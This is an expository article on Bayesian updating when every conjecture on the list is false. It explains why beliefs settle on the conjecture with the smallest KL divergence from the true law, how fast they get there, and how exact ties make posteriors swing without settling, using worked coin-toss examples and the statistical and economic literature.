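# Bayesian learning when every conjecture is false: where the beliefs go

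## The problem: updating on a list that leaves out the truth

Bayesian learning is a rule for revising degrees of belief in response to evidence. The learner starts with some hypotheses about how its observations arise, gives each one a probability, and after every observation shifts probability toward the hypotheses that made that observation more likely. Most of the classical theorems about the rule assume that one of the hypotheses is true. This is a strong assumption, and since the 1960s statisticians, economists and philosophers of science have worked out what happens without it. The learner still updates, its beliefs usually settle somewhere, and an outsider who knows the true process can often predict where.

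Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 on every toss, but an agent watching it considers only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 possible. As the tosses accumulate, the agent becomes almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.6. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2026) give this example in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*.

### Updating by hand

Each of the four values is a conjecture, a fully specified probability model of the data that the agent considers possible. The conjecture set is the finite list of conjectures to which the agent gives positive probability before seeing any data, and those starting probabilities are its prior. The likelihood of a conjecture is the probability it assigns to the data the agent has seen. The posterior is the set of probabilities the agent gives the conjectures after taking those data into account. A conjecture set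 is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data, whether or not the agent calculates its posterior correctly.

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) state Bayes' theorem in its usual form in *The Bayesian Way*, a general introduction to the method. For a finite list, an agent multiplies each conjecture's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one. An agent that starts with a prior of 0.25 on each conjecture and sees heads gets products of 0.0625, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.225. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5125, gives the second row of the table below. The later rows repeat the step for tails, tails and heads.

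| Tosses so far | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Heads | 0.122 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.439 |
| Heads, tails | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 0.124 |
| Heads, tails, tails | 0.358 | 0.374 | 0.245 | 0.023 |
| Heads, tails, tails, heads | 0.243 | 0.304 | 0.397 | 0.056 |

The lead changes with every toss, which is normal so early on. It is easier to see what drives these numbers by comparing two conjectures at a time. The sum in the denominator is the same for both, so it cancels, and Bayes' rule takes its odds form:

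posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B)

Each heads multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each tails multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. One heads and one tails together multiply them by 8/7. Two of each multiply them by 64/49, about 1.31, which is the ratio of 0.397 to 0.304 in the last row. A hundred tosses with fifty heads would bring the odds to nearly 800 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, as Liang (2022) writes in the graduate lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Each heads adds about 0.69 to the log odds, and each tails subtracts about 0.56.

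The fair coin is not on the list. It gives the four tosses in the table a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, while the best of the listed conjectures, 0.6, gives them 0.0576. Had 0.5 been listed, every pair of one heads and one tails would have multiplied its odds against 0.6 by 25/24, and over a long run of tosses it would have ended up with nearly all the probability. But its prior is zero, so its posterior stays zero whatever the likelihood ratio. The same holds for model sets far larger than a list of four. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, point out that if the prior puts all its mass on a model some distance from the truth, the posterior must too.

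So a posterior only ranks the listed conjectures against each other. A probability of 0.99 on 0.6 means that 0.6 has fitted the record much better than 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9 have, but 0.6 may still fit badly. Liang gives an example in which the favored conjecture fits far better than its rival and still fits badly. An agent allows for two states, A and B. Signal *a* has some probability above one half in state A, and signal *b* has that same probability in state B. The agent then sees only *a*. If the probability is two thirds and the agent starts out undecided, ten such signals in a row bring the odds on A to 1,024 to 1, although the agent had given such a run less than one chance in a hundred. That low probability doesn't by itself show a bad fit, since any particular long sequence is improbable even under a correct model. The frequency of *a* does, because under either of the agent's conjectures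 it should have drifted toward two thirds or one third. As the unbroken run of *a* continues, the agent becomes surer that *a* will come up only two times in three from then on.

### The true law and the agent's own law

The coin example involves two probability distributions, and much misunderstanding of misspecified learning comes from confusing them. The true law is the distribution that generates the data, which here means independent tosses, each with a 0.5 chance of heads. The agent's own law is the distribution it uses to predict the data, which is the average of its conjectures, weighted by its prior. Sosa and colleagues call this by its standard statistical name, the prior predictive distribution.

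The agent's law and the true law nearly agree on the first toss. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.5125, the average of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.5. The laws differ more over two tosses. The true law gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25, while the agent's law gives about 0.33, because a first heads would shift the agent toward 0.9 and raise its forecast for the second toss. Over an endless run of tosses, the two laws disagree completely. The agent expects the share of heads to settle at 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, each with probability one quarter, and gives probability zero to its settling at 0.5. Under the true law, it settles at 0.5 with probability one.

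Yet the agent never observes anything that rules out any of its conjectures. Every finite sequence of heads and tails has positive probability under all four conjectures, so any record could have arisen by chance. Bayes' rule therefore keeps producing well-defined posteriors even though every conjecture on the list is false.

### What the agent can be sure of

The agent has a proof that its beliefs will converge. The argument goes back to Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem and starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction. The agent's posterior on 0.6 begins at 0.25. The agent gives heads probability 0.5125, which would raise that posterior to 0.293, and tails probability 0.4875, which would lower it to 0.205. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly 0.25. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property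 a martingale, and a gambler's fortune in a fair game is another example.

If a ticket pays 1 when the 0.6 conjecture is true and nothing otherwise, the agent's fair price for it is its current posterior for that conjecture, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the price kept swinging forever between 0.3 and 0.7, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.3 and sell at 0.7, making unlimited profits while the possible loss stayed below the price of one ticket. No scheme with such a limited loss can make money on average in a fair game. The agent must therefore give probability zero to endless swings between 0.3 and 0.7, and by the same reasoning to endless swings between any other two levels, so it must give probability 1 to the posterior converging. Doob's theorem also shows that the posterior converges on the true conjecture, provided that different conjectures predict different data.

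All of this holds with probability one under the agent's own law, which is an average over the four conjectures. An average of probabilities can equal one only if each of them equals one, so the guarantee holds under each conjecture separately, and therefore for the actual coin if the truth is on the list. A coin with a chance of 0.3, for example, would lead this agent to 0.3. For a coin that is off the list, the argument fails at its first step. If heads and tails have probability 0.5 each, the average price of the ticket after one toss is 0.249, not 0.25. The difference is tiny, but the argument requires the game to be exactly fair under the law that generates the tosses.

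The agent is certain that its beliefs will converge, but it can be wrong. With the list 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, they do converge, though to a falsehood. If the list holds only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent is just as certain, but its beliefs never converge. Esponda and Pouzo show that under the fair coin its posterior on 0.25 keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0 and arbitrarily close to 1.

Doob's theorem guarantees success only on a set of truths to which the prior gives probability one, and statisticians have long argued over how much that is worth. The standard complaint, which Miller (2018) repeats in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, is that the theorem applies even to an agent that puts its whole prior on a single value, and that agent will learn nothing unless the value happens to be right. Miller thinks this misses the point, because a well-chosen prior spreads over the whole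 space of possibilities. The exceptions are then negligible in size, though nobody can say whether a given truth is among them. This defence seems fair for priors of that kind, but it doesn't help with a finite list, where the exceptions are every value between 0 and 1 apart from four.

### Why the truth goes missing

An agent learning about a coin could spread its prior over every chance of heads from 0 to 1, but even that larger set leaves out coins whose tosses depend on one another or whose bias drifts as they wear. Outside textbook problems, it is hard to write down a set that surely contains the truth, and often nobody tries. Some agents leave the truth out on purpose, knowingly using a simplified model because the full one would be too complex to represent or because their signals are too coarse to support it. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014, final version 2016), Esponda and Pouzo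 mention costly attention and the wish to avoid over-fitting as further reasons. An agent with limited computing power has a similar reason, because each extra conjecture adds another likelihood to compute at every step.

In other cases the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises students after a good performance and criticises them after a bad one. Performances are pure chance, so a good one tends to be followed by a worse one and a bad one by a better one, whatever the instructor does. But every conjecture on the instructor's list treats the change from one performance to the next as the effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. The instructor therefore concludes that praise hurts and criticism helps, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen that belief.

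Where the beliefs go depends on the list, the true law and, in some cases, the prior, but not on why the truth was left out. The reason matters a good deal for whether the agent might revise its list, because an agent that simplified on purpose knows that the list leaves out the truth.

### How the subject came together

Berk (1966) began the statistical half of the theory with *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which dropped the assumption of a true model and proved that the posterior still ends up confined to the conjectures closest to the true law. Economists came to the problem separately. In 1973 Frank Hahn described an economy in equilibrium as one in which new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory, and in unpublished work that year Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green asked when people with inaccurate models could reach such a state. Alan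 Kirman's 1975 model had two competing firms, neither aware that its sales depended on the other's choices. Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel (2004), in *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game*, recount how the firms' estimates could lead the market to an outcome other than the one full information would produce, and they quote Kirman's later verdict that "the model learns from the agents". None of this early work made systematic use of Berk's theorem. Economists went on building particular cases. In *Bayesian learning in mis-specified models*, for example, Schinkel, Tuinstra and Vermeulen (2000) model sellers who apply Bayes' rule to the false conjecture that their sales depend on their own price alone. In 2016 Esponda and Pouzo connected the statistical and economic work by extending the statistical results to agents whose actions affect what they observe, and named the resting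 points of such learning Berk–Nash equilibria.

Predicting where an agent's beliefs will go means answering several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The first is which conjecture on the list is closest to the true law, and by what measure. The next is how many observations the agent needs before its beliefs concentrate on that conjecture, and whether another conjecture ties with it. If the agent's actions affect its data, the closest conjecture may change with its behaviour. We then have to find the combinations of belief and behaviour that sustain each other, and work out whether the agent ever settles into one and, if there are several, which. Another question is whether a second agent with a different prior would end up making the same forecasts from the same evidence. The last two questions are more practical. They are whether the conjecture the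 agent settles on is good enough to act on, and whether the agent can detect that every conjecture on the list is wrong.

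## Find the closest conjecture: the measure of discrepancy and why it governs

In the coin example, each heads raises the log posterior odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by more than each tails lowers them. A fair coin produces the two equally often, so the log odds rise by about 0.067 per toss on average. Over a long run, this average rise outweighs the random variation between tosses, and the agent becomes nearly certain that 0.3 is wrong. To find where the agent's beliefs end up, we need this average drift for every pair of conjectures on the list.

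### From likelihood ratios to a divergence

Take two conjectures, A and B, and write A(x) for the probability that A gives to an observation x. (With continuous data, probability densities take the place of probabilities.) If the observations are independent, each one adds log(A(x) ÷ B(x)) to the log posterior odds of A to B. To find the average size of this step, bring in the true probability p(x), which cancels:

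log(A(x) ÷ B(x)) = log(p(x) ÷ B(x)) − log(p(x) ÷ A(x))

The average of log(p(x) ÷ A(x)) under the true law is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of A from the true law. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. It measures how much lower A's log probability is than the true law's, on average per observation, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The log odds of A to B therefore drift by B's divergence minus A's, a difference called the discrepancy gap. The closest conjecture is the one with the smallest divergence.

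For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and whose conjectured chance is q, the divergence is

p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

With p = 0.5, the four conjectures come out as follows.

| Conjecture | KL divergence from the fair coin (nats) | Gap to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0204 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.0872 | 0.0668 |
| 0.25 | 0.1438 | 0.1234 |
| 0.9 | 0.5108 | 0.4904 |

So belief goes to 0.6. The conjecture 0.9, which led after the first heads in the earlier table, has by far the largest divergence and declines fastest.

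The KL divergence matters because of how Bayesian updating works, so we don't need a separate argument that it is a sensible way to compare distributions. The data move the log posterior odds only through the log likelihood ratios, and the KL divergences determine the average size of those ratios. An agent's beliefs will therefore go where the KL divergence is smallest, even if the agent has never heard of the measure or cares about a quite different kind of error.

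### The proof for a finite list

In the lecture notes *Frontiers of Statistics*, Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2019) prove that belief converges on the truth when the truth is on a finite list. Their proof also covers a list of false conjectures once the closest conjecture, C, replaces the truth. Let A be any other conjecture, with a gap of g between A and C. The log posterior odds of A to C, divided by n, equal the log prior odds divided by n plus the average of n independent log likelihood ratios. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows because the log prior odds are fixed. By the law of large numbers, the average converges with probability one to its expected value, −g. The log posterior odds therefore fall roughly like −gn, without limit, and the odds of A to C go to zero.

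This holds for every rival of C, and there are finitely many rivals, so the sum of their odds against C also goes to zero. The posterior probability of C equals 1 ÷ (1 + that sum), so it goes to one. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' version, C is the true law and has a divergence of zero, so the drift is minus the rival's divergence. When the true law is not among the conjectures, both divergences are positive, and the drift is C's divergence minus the rival's.

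The classical result is thus a special case, provided that the true law always has a smaller KL divergence than a false conjecture. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short proof. Averaging the ratio A(x) ÷ p(x) under the true law amounts to adding up A's probabilities, so the average is at most 1. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so log(A(x) ÷ p(x)) has an average of at most zero. The KL divergence is minus that average, so it is never negative, and it equals zero only when A and the true law are the same distribution.

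The argument requires a single closest conjecture with a positive prior, but the size of that prior doesn't affect where the beliefs converge. A prior of one in a million starts the log odds at about −13.8, and a steady drift eventually overcomes this fixed amount. If two conjectures tie for closest, the drift between them is zero and the law of large numbers no longer determines which one the beliefs favor.

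A less obvious requirement is that the expected log likelihood ratios exist and are finite. With coins this fails only if a conjecture gives heads or tails probability zero, but with unbounded data it can fail in other ways. Suppose an agent considers two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with variance 1, one with mean 0 and one with mean 1, while the data come from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, which is symmetric and single-peaked but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. Each observation x changes the log odds of the second conjecture to the first by x − 0.5. The average of n Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single one, so it doesn't converge as data accumulate. If the agent starts with equal priors, then after a million observations there is still a 35% chance that it considers the conjecture with mean 1 more probable.

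### Closeness is not ordinary distance

Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.1 and the list contains only 0.01 and 0.2. The value 0.01 is nearer to the truth in plain difference, but its divergence is 0.144, against 0.037 for 0.2. A typical run of ten tosses has one heads and nine tails. The heads multiplies the odds of 0.2 against 0.01 by 20, and each tails multiplies them by 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, so the ten tosses nearly triple the odds in favor of 0.2. The slightly better forecast of tails under 0.01 doesn't make up for its poor forecast of heads.

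Esponda and Pouzo use the coin to show that the divergence is not symmetric. From a truth of 0.5 to a conjecture of 0.9 it is 0.511, but from a truth of 0.9 to a conjecture of 0.5 it is 0.368. Mixing up the two directions can lead to the wrong prediction. If the truth is 0.1 and the conjectures are 0.03 and 0.2, the divergences are 0.053 and 0.037, so belief goes to 0.2. Averaging with each conjecture's probabilities instead gives 0.037 and 0.044, which would point to 0.03. The averaging has to use the true probabilities because they determine how often each outcome occurs. The divergence is therefore much larger when a conjecture gives a low probability to something that happens regularly than when it gives some probability to something that rarely or never happens.

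A conjecture that rules out a possible outcome has infinite divergence. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.1 and a conjecture says heads never occurs. Its posterior may rise during an opening run of tails, but the first heads reduces it to zero, and no later data can raise it again. Giving positive probability to an impossible outcome is a much milder mistake. If the coin never lands heads, a conjecture that puts the chance of heads at 0.1 has a divergence of only 0.105. No single toss eliminates it, though its posterior slowly shrinks relative to that of any conjecture that gives tails a higher probability.

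If every conjecture on the list rules out something that then happens, all the products in Bayes' rule are zero, and the rule would require dividing by zero. Shalizi (2009) says in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that the paper's methods seem to be of no use when every conjecture has an infinite divergence. An agent can avoid the division by zero by including at least one conjecture that gives some probability to every outcome.

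### Squared error and maximum likelihood

In one common case, closeness does reduce to ordinary distance. Suppose each conjecture says that the data are a fixed number plus Gaussian noise with known variance σ². If the true law is also Gaussian with that variance, the divergence is

(conjectured mean − true mean)² ÷ 2σ²

as the Stanford notes show. If the true law has some other shape but a finite variance, each divergence also contains a constant, which is the same for all the conjectures and drops out of the gaps. So the conjecture whose mean is nearest the true mean wins, even though all of them describe the noise wrongly. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a much larger version of this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Under their conditions, an agent that assumes Gaussian errors can still learn the right curve relating one variable to another when the errors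 are not Gaussian.

This depends on the conjectures sharing one variance. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates under Possibly Incorrect Models*, study Gaussian conjectures whose variance depends on their mean. In a simple case of their formula, the variance is one plus the square of the mean, so a conjecture with mean 0 has variance 1, and one with mean 1 has variance 2. Suppose the true law is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3. The first conjecture has the right mean, but its divergence is about 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the second. An agent choosing between the two becomes certain of the wrong mean, because the second conjecture describes the spread of the data better. The closest conjecture fits best overall, but it can be wrong about the quantity the agent wants to know even when a rival has that quantity right.

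Statisticians who do not use priors face the same problem. Their standard method, maximum likelihood, selects the conjecture that gives the observed data the highest probability. It compares the same sums of log likelihoods as Bayes' rule, so on a finite list with a single closest conjecture it eventually selects that one too. In 1982 the econometrician White found that, for continuous families of conjectures, the estimate converges even when the family is wrong, to the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true law. That member may not give the right value for a particular quantity of interest, and the standard significance tests are no longer valid.

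The Stanford notes work through an example with an exponential distribution, the usual simple model for waiting times. The maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is one divided by the average wait. If the true waits follow some other distribution, the fitted distribution therefore tends to the exponential with the correct average wait, though it may be wrong in other respects. The usual formula for the estimate's margin of error depends on the model being right, so the notes derive a replacement. Bunke and Milhaud show that Bayesian estimates need a similar correction.

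### When observations depend on one another

So far each observation has been independent of the others, but in many processes it depends on what came before. Suppose a coin repeats its previous outcome with probability 0.9, so it produces long runs but still lands heads half the time. One conjecture is a fair coin with independent tosses. Another is a coin that lands heads after heads with probability 0.9 but tails after tails with probability only 0.7, which implies that 75% of all tosses are heads. The fair coin has the overall frequency exactly right, but its forecasts are further from the truth. It always gives a repeat probability 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9, a divergence of 0.368 on every toss. The other conjecture is exactly right after heads and has a divergence of 0.116 after tails, for an average of 0.058.

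In such cases the measure of discrepancy is a divergence rate, the limit as t grows of the KL divergence between the true law and the conjecture for a whole record of t observations, divided by t. For independent observations, this is the ordinary divergence. Shalizi replaces the law of large numbers with an assumption from information theory, the asymptotic equipartition property. Under this assumption, for each conjecture, the log of its likelihood relative to the true one, divided by t, converges to minus the divergence rate with probability one. For a finite list with one closest conjecture, no further assumption is needed, and the rest of the proof is the same as before, with gaps between divergence rates in place of gaps between divergences.

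Shalizi found these results through an analogy with natural selection. Each conjecture corresponds to a type of organism, its posterior probability to that type's share of the population, and its likelihood to the type's fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above the current average.

His main example also shows that a closest conjecture, which always exists on a finite list, need not exist on an infinite one. The process produces strings of zeros and ones in which every completed block of ones has an even length. To forecast the next symbol correctly, an agent must know whether the current block of ones has an odd or even length so far, and the block may have started any number of steps ago. Suppose the agent considers every model that forecasts from some fixed number of preceding symbols. The smallest achievable divergence rate is about 0.174 with no memory, 0.144 with one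 symbol of memory, and 0.087 with two. It keeps falling toward zero as the memory gets longer, but no model on the list reaches zero, so there is always a better one.

### What a finite list avoids

Berk's 1966 theorem already applied to some infinite sets of conjectures. Berk used the term "asymptotic carrier" for the best-fitting conjectures in the prior's support. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which belief concentrates on a single conjecture. These results and the later ones need assumptions that a finite list of conjectures satisfies automatically.

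Convergence also depends on how much probability the prior puts near the closest conjecture, since a prior spread smoothly over a continuum gives each single value probability zero. For sets that contain the truth, Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that belief converges on it if the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighborhood of the true law (all the conjectures within a given small divergence of it) and if statistical tests can reliably separate the truth from the alternatives. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. As Esponda and Pouzo explain, a prior can come near every possible distribution in a looser sense of "near" and still give no probability to small KL neighborhoods of the truth, in which case the agent never learns the truth.

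The other difficulty is that the law of large numbers applies to each conjecture separately, and in an infinite set there can always be some conjectures that have fit the data well so far by luck. Shalizi points out that for any record there is a conjecture that the record will repeat endlessly. This conjecture gives the record so far a probability of 1 but usually fails within a few more observations. Unlike a finite set, which soon runs out of such conjectures, an infinite set can always contain another that fits the longer record.

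Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives half its prior to the conjecture 0.6 and half to the repeating conjectures. Within the second half, patterns of length k get a total weight proportional to 1/k², shared equally among the 2ᵏ patterns of that length. After t tosses, half of them heads, the odds of the repeating conjectures against 0.6 are roughly (0.6 ÷ t) × e^(0.0204t), where 0.0204 is the divergence of 0.6. After 1,000 tosses those odds are more than 400,000 to 1, so the agent has abandoned the only conjecture with a finite divergence for conjectures with infinite divergences. If the list had contained 0.5 instead of 0.6, the exponential factor would have been absent and the odds would have shrunk toward zero, so in this example an infinite list does no harm as long as it contains the truth.

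The posterior favors the repeating conjectures because a group's posterior probability depends on how well its average fits. Each conjecture alone is a hopeless model of a fair coin, but their average gives about the same forecasts as a fair coin. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) rules this out for independent data by requiring every average of the conjectures in a group, as well as each single conjecture, to be further from the truth than the closest conjecture by at least some fixed amount. The posterior probability of such a group goes to zero, as long as the prior gives enough weight to the neighborhood of the closest conjecture. If finitely many such groups cover all the conjectures that are not near the closest one, the argument for a finite list applies to the groups.

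Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same idea for sets that need more groups as the agent looks at finer differences. Their conditions limit how fast the number of groups may grow and how little prior weight may lie near the closest conjecture. The limit on groups guarantees that tests can separate the closest conjecture from the rest, which Esponda and Pouzo regard as the harder part when no conjecture is true. Shalizi instead limits the prior weight on conjectures whose likelihoods are slow to settle. That weight must shrink exponentially with the number of observations, at more than twice the smallest divergence rate on the list. In the coin example, the rate would have to exceed 0.04 per toss, so weights proportional to 1/t² shrink too slowly. Because the required rate depends on the true law, the agent can't verify the condition by inspecting its prior. Shalizi doubts that conditions on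 the prior alone could guarantee convergence under misspecification, at least with the techniques in the paper.

For many ordinary models the conditions are mild. Esponda and Pouzo need little more than a closed and bounded range of parameter values, likelihoods that vary continuously with the parameter and never differ too wildly from the true probabilities, and a prior density that stays above some positive level. Bunke and Milhaud allow an unbounded range and prove a stronger kind of convergence, in which the expected distance from the closest values also goes to zero. When there is only one closest value, the posterior mean therefore converges to it. This would not follow just from nearly all the probability being close to that value, because a small remainder far away can distort the mean. For example, a probability of 1/n at a distance of n² vanishes as n grows but moves the mean by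 n.

Grünwald and Langford give a case from machine learning in which convergence fails on a countably infinite list. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, they consider an agent choosing among rules that label each input 0 or 1. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent turns each labelling rule into a probability model by assuming that it errs equally often on every kind of input. This assumption is common, but it is false in their example. The best rule on the list errs 20% of the time, but the rule the agent considers most probable can keep erring almost 36% of the time, however much data the agent sees. A similar problem can occur temporarily with a long finite list. They find that with n rules, Bayesian inference does worse than a simpler non-Bayesian method as long as the number of observations is below the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about 20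 for a million rules.

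## Estimate how long it takes, and check for ties

The discrepancy gap determines how fast belief moves as well as where it goes. With a fair coin, the gap between 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.067 nats, so after n tosses the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 have typically fallen by a factor of about e^(0.067n). Esponda and Pouzo give the general result that the posterior probability of any closed set of conjectures that excludes the closest ones shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between the set's best member and the closest conjecture. On a finite list, the runner-up therefore takes longest to eliminate. With the list 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of 0.9 becomes negligible within a few dozen tosses, and soon most of the probability not on 0.6 is on 0.3.

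### Drift against noise

An unfavorable prior delays the result by a predictable amount. If the agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against 0.6, the log odds begin at −6.9 and take about 103 tosses to reach zero at a drift of 0.067 per toss. Each further factor of ten in those starting odds adds about 34 tosses.

Chance causes a longer and less predictable delay, because individual steps are much larger than the drift. The standard deviation of a step is 0.626, more than nine times the average step. Over n tosses, the total drift grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √n. After 100 tosses, the expected log odds are 6.7 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so an agent that started with equal priors still favors 0.3 about 14% of the time. After 400 tosses, the expected log odds are 26.7 with a standard deviation of 12.5, and the agent favors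 0.3 only about 2% of the time.

If the gap is g and the standard deviation per observation is σ, the accumulated drift equals one standard deviation of the total after (σ ÷ g)² observations. Before then, the ranking of the two conjectures is largely luck. The table gives this number of observations for each rival to the 0.6 conjecture when the coin is fair.

| Rival of 0.6 | Gap (nats) | Standard deviation per toss | Tosses until drift equals one standard deviation | Tosses to overcome a 1,000 to 1 prior | Chance that the rival leads after 100 tosses |
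|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.626 | 88 | 103 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.123 | 0.752 | 37 | 56 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.490 | 0.896 | 3 | 14 | under 0.001% |

At the average rate of drift, an agent would reach 99% confidence in 0.6 over 0.3 after 69 tosses. But it takes about 600 tosses before 99% of agents have reached that confidence.

The exponential rate also predicts the log odds much better than the odds themselves. After 1,000 tosses, the expected odds are about 10²⁹ to 1 against 0.3, but a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides that figure by 400 million. This makes no practical difference here, since the agent is certain either way, but it matters a great deal when the gap is small.

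### Bounds for a finite record

The law of large numbers guarantees that beliefs eventually concentrate on the better conjecture, but not how soon. *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2023) proves two bounds that hold after a finite number of observations, for data with finitely many possible outcomes.

Their first bound requires no true law at all. Take any record of t observations that at least one conjecture allows, and measure each conjecture's KL divergence from the observed frequencies. Then choose a tolerance ε and put into one group all the conjectures whose divergence is within ε of the smallest. The odds of this group against all the others are at least

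A × e^(αεt)

for any α below 1, where A depends on the prior and the tolerance but not on what the agent observed. With a finite list, A can simply be the smallest prior probability on it. The reason is easy to see in that case. A conjecture's likelihood is e^(−t × its divergence) times a factor common to all of them, so every conjecture outside the group has a likelihood below e^(−εt) times that of the best one.

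For four conjectures with equal priors, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 tosses, the odds in favor of the group are at least 5,500 to 1. This bound holds even if the coin's bias drifted during the tosses or somebody chose the outcomes to mislead the agent. Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar bound in 1990, but only for priors that cover every possible distribution, which rules out finite lists of conjectures.

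The second bound again assumes a fixed true law and independent observations. There is then some positive K such that, except with a probability of order e^(−Kt), the agent assigns probability at least 1 − e^(−Kt) to the neighborhood of the closest conjectures. K can be much smaller than the gap, because it must also account for the chance of an unrepresentative record. An agent with equal priors favors 0.3 over 0.6 whenever fewer than 44.7% of the tosses are heads. With a fair coin, the probability of that falls only like e^(−0.0057t). Allowing for this, the largest K that works for these two conjectures is about 0.0049, less than a tenth of the gap.

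The tolerance in the first bound is essential, as Fudenberg and colleagues show with a record that alternates heads, tails, heads, tails. Suppose the agent starts by considering 0.25 and 0.75 equally likely. After every odd-numbered toss, 0.75 fits the record strictly better, yet the odds in its favor are only 3 to 1, however long the record is. The difference between the two divergences is ln 3 divided by the number of tosses, so it shrinks as fast as the number of tosses grows. Both conjectures eventually fall within any fixed tolerance, so the bound doesn't separate them.

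### An exact tie

Now suppose a fair coin produces the tosses at random. Berk used this tie to show that a posterior need not converge. Each heads multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by 3, and each tails divides them by 3. Each toss therefore moves the log odds up or down by ln 3, about 1.1, with equal probability, so they follow a random walk with no drift.

Such a walk never settles. In a series of fair coin tosses, the chance that heads gets m ahead before tails gets k ahead is k ÷ (k + m). For a fixed m, this goes to one as k grows, so heads will eventually get m ahead, however large m is. The same is true of tails. The argument also works from any position the walk has reached, so both events happen infinitely often, and the posterior swings with them. Even a prior of a million to one doesn't prevent this, because it shifts the starting point by less than 13 steps.

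At any given time the agent is probably very sure of one of the two equally bad conjectures. After 10,000 tosses, an imbalance of 100 between heads and tails is typical, and it produces odds of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, to 1 in favor of one of them. The chance that the agent gives both conjectures more than 1% is about 4%. For a tie between 0.4 and 0.6, where each toss shifts the odds less, Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate that this chance is 27% after 1,000 tosses and 0.9% after a million. Two agents who watch separate runs of the same coin can easily become certain of opposite conjectures.

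In this example, learning also makes the agent's forecasts worse. With equal priors on 0.25 and 0.75, its first forecast is a 0.5 chance of heads, which is correct. As the tosses accumulate, the forecast is close to 0.25 or 0.75 nearly all the time.

The changes of mind become so rare that an observer could mistake the agent's behavior for convergence. By Paul Lévy's arcsine law, one of the two conjectures leads for at least 90% of the time in about 41% of long runs. The agent itself has even less reason to expect a reversal. Once heads is 100 ahead, the conjecture 0.75 implies that tails has a 3⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of ever catching up, although with a fair coin it will do so with probability one.

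An agent that doesn't know the true law can still check whether its two leading conjectures might be tied. It adds up the log likelihood ratios for all n observations and compares the total with its standard deviation, which it estimates by multiplying the standard deviation of the individual ratios by √n. After 10,000 tosses with an imbalance of 100, the total is 110 nats and its standard deviation is also 110. In an exact tie, a lead that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, although Bayes' rule turns it into odds of 5 × 10⁴⁷. In 1989 the econometrician Quang Vuong built a standard test on the ratio of the total to its standard deviation.

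### Near-ties last a long time

Exact ties are rare without symmetry in the problem. For the conjectures 0.3 and 0.6, a tie occurs only if the coin's chance of heads is about 0.4467, but a coin close to that value behaves almost the same way for a long time. At 0.45, the gap in favor of 0.6 is only 0.004 nats, and it takes about 23,000 tosses for the drift to match one standard deviation, compared with 88 for a fair coin. Halving a gap doubles the time needed to overcome a bad prior but quadruples the time needed to overcome noise.

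During that time the agent can be confidently wrong. Yang and Zhu consider a fair coin and two conjectures about its probability of heads, 0.42 and 0.6. Although 0.42 is slightly closer to the truth, after 1,000 tosses the agent gives more than 99% to 0.6 in 14.8% of runs. The chance of such an error stays above 1% between 36 and 11,611 tosses. It is small at first because a few tosses cannot produce extreme odds. It peaks at around 600 tosses, when the random swings are large enough for near-certainty but the drift toward 0.42 is still weak.

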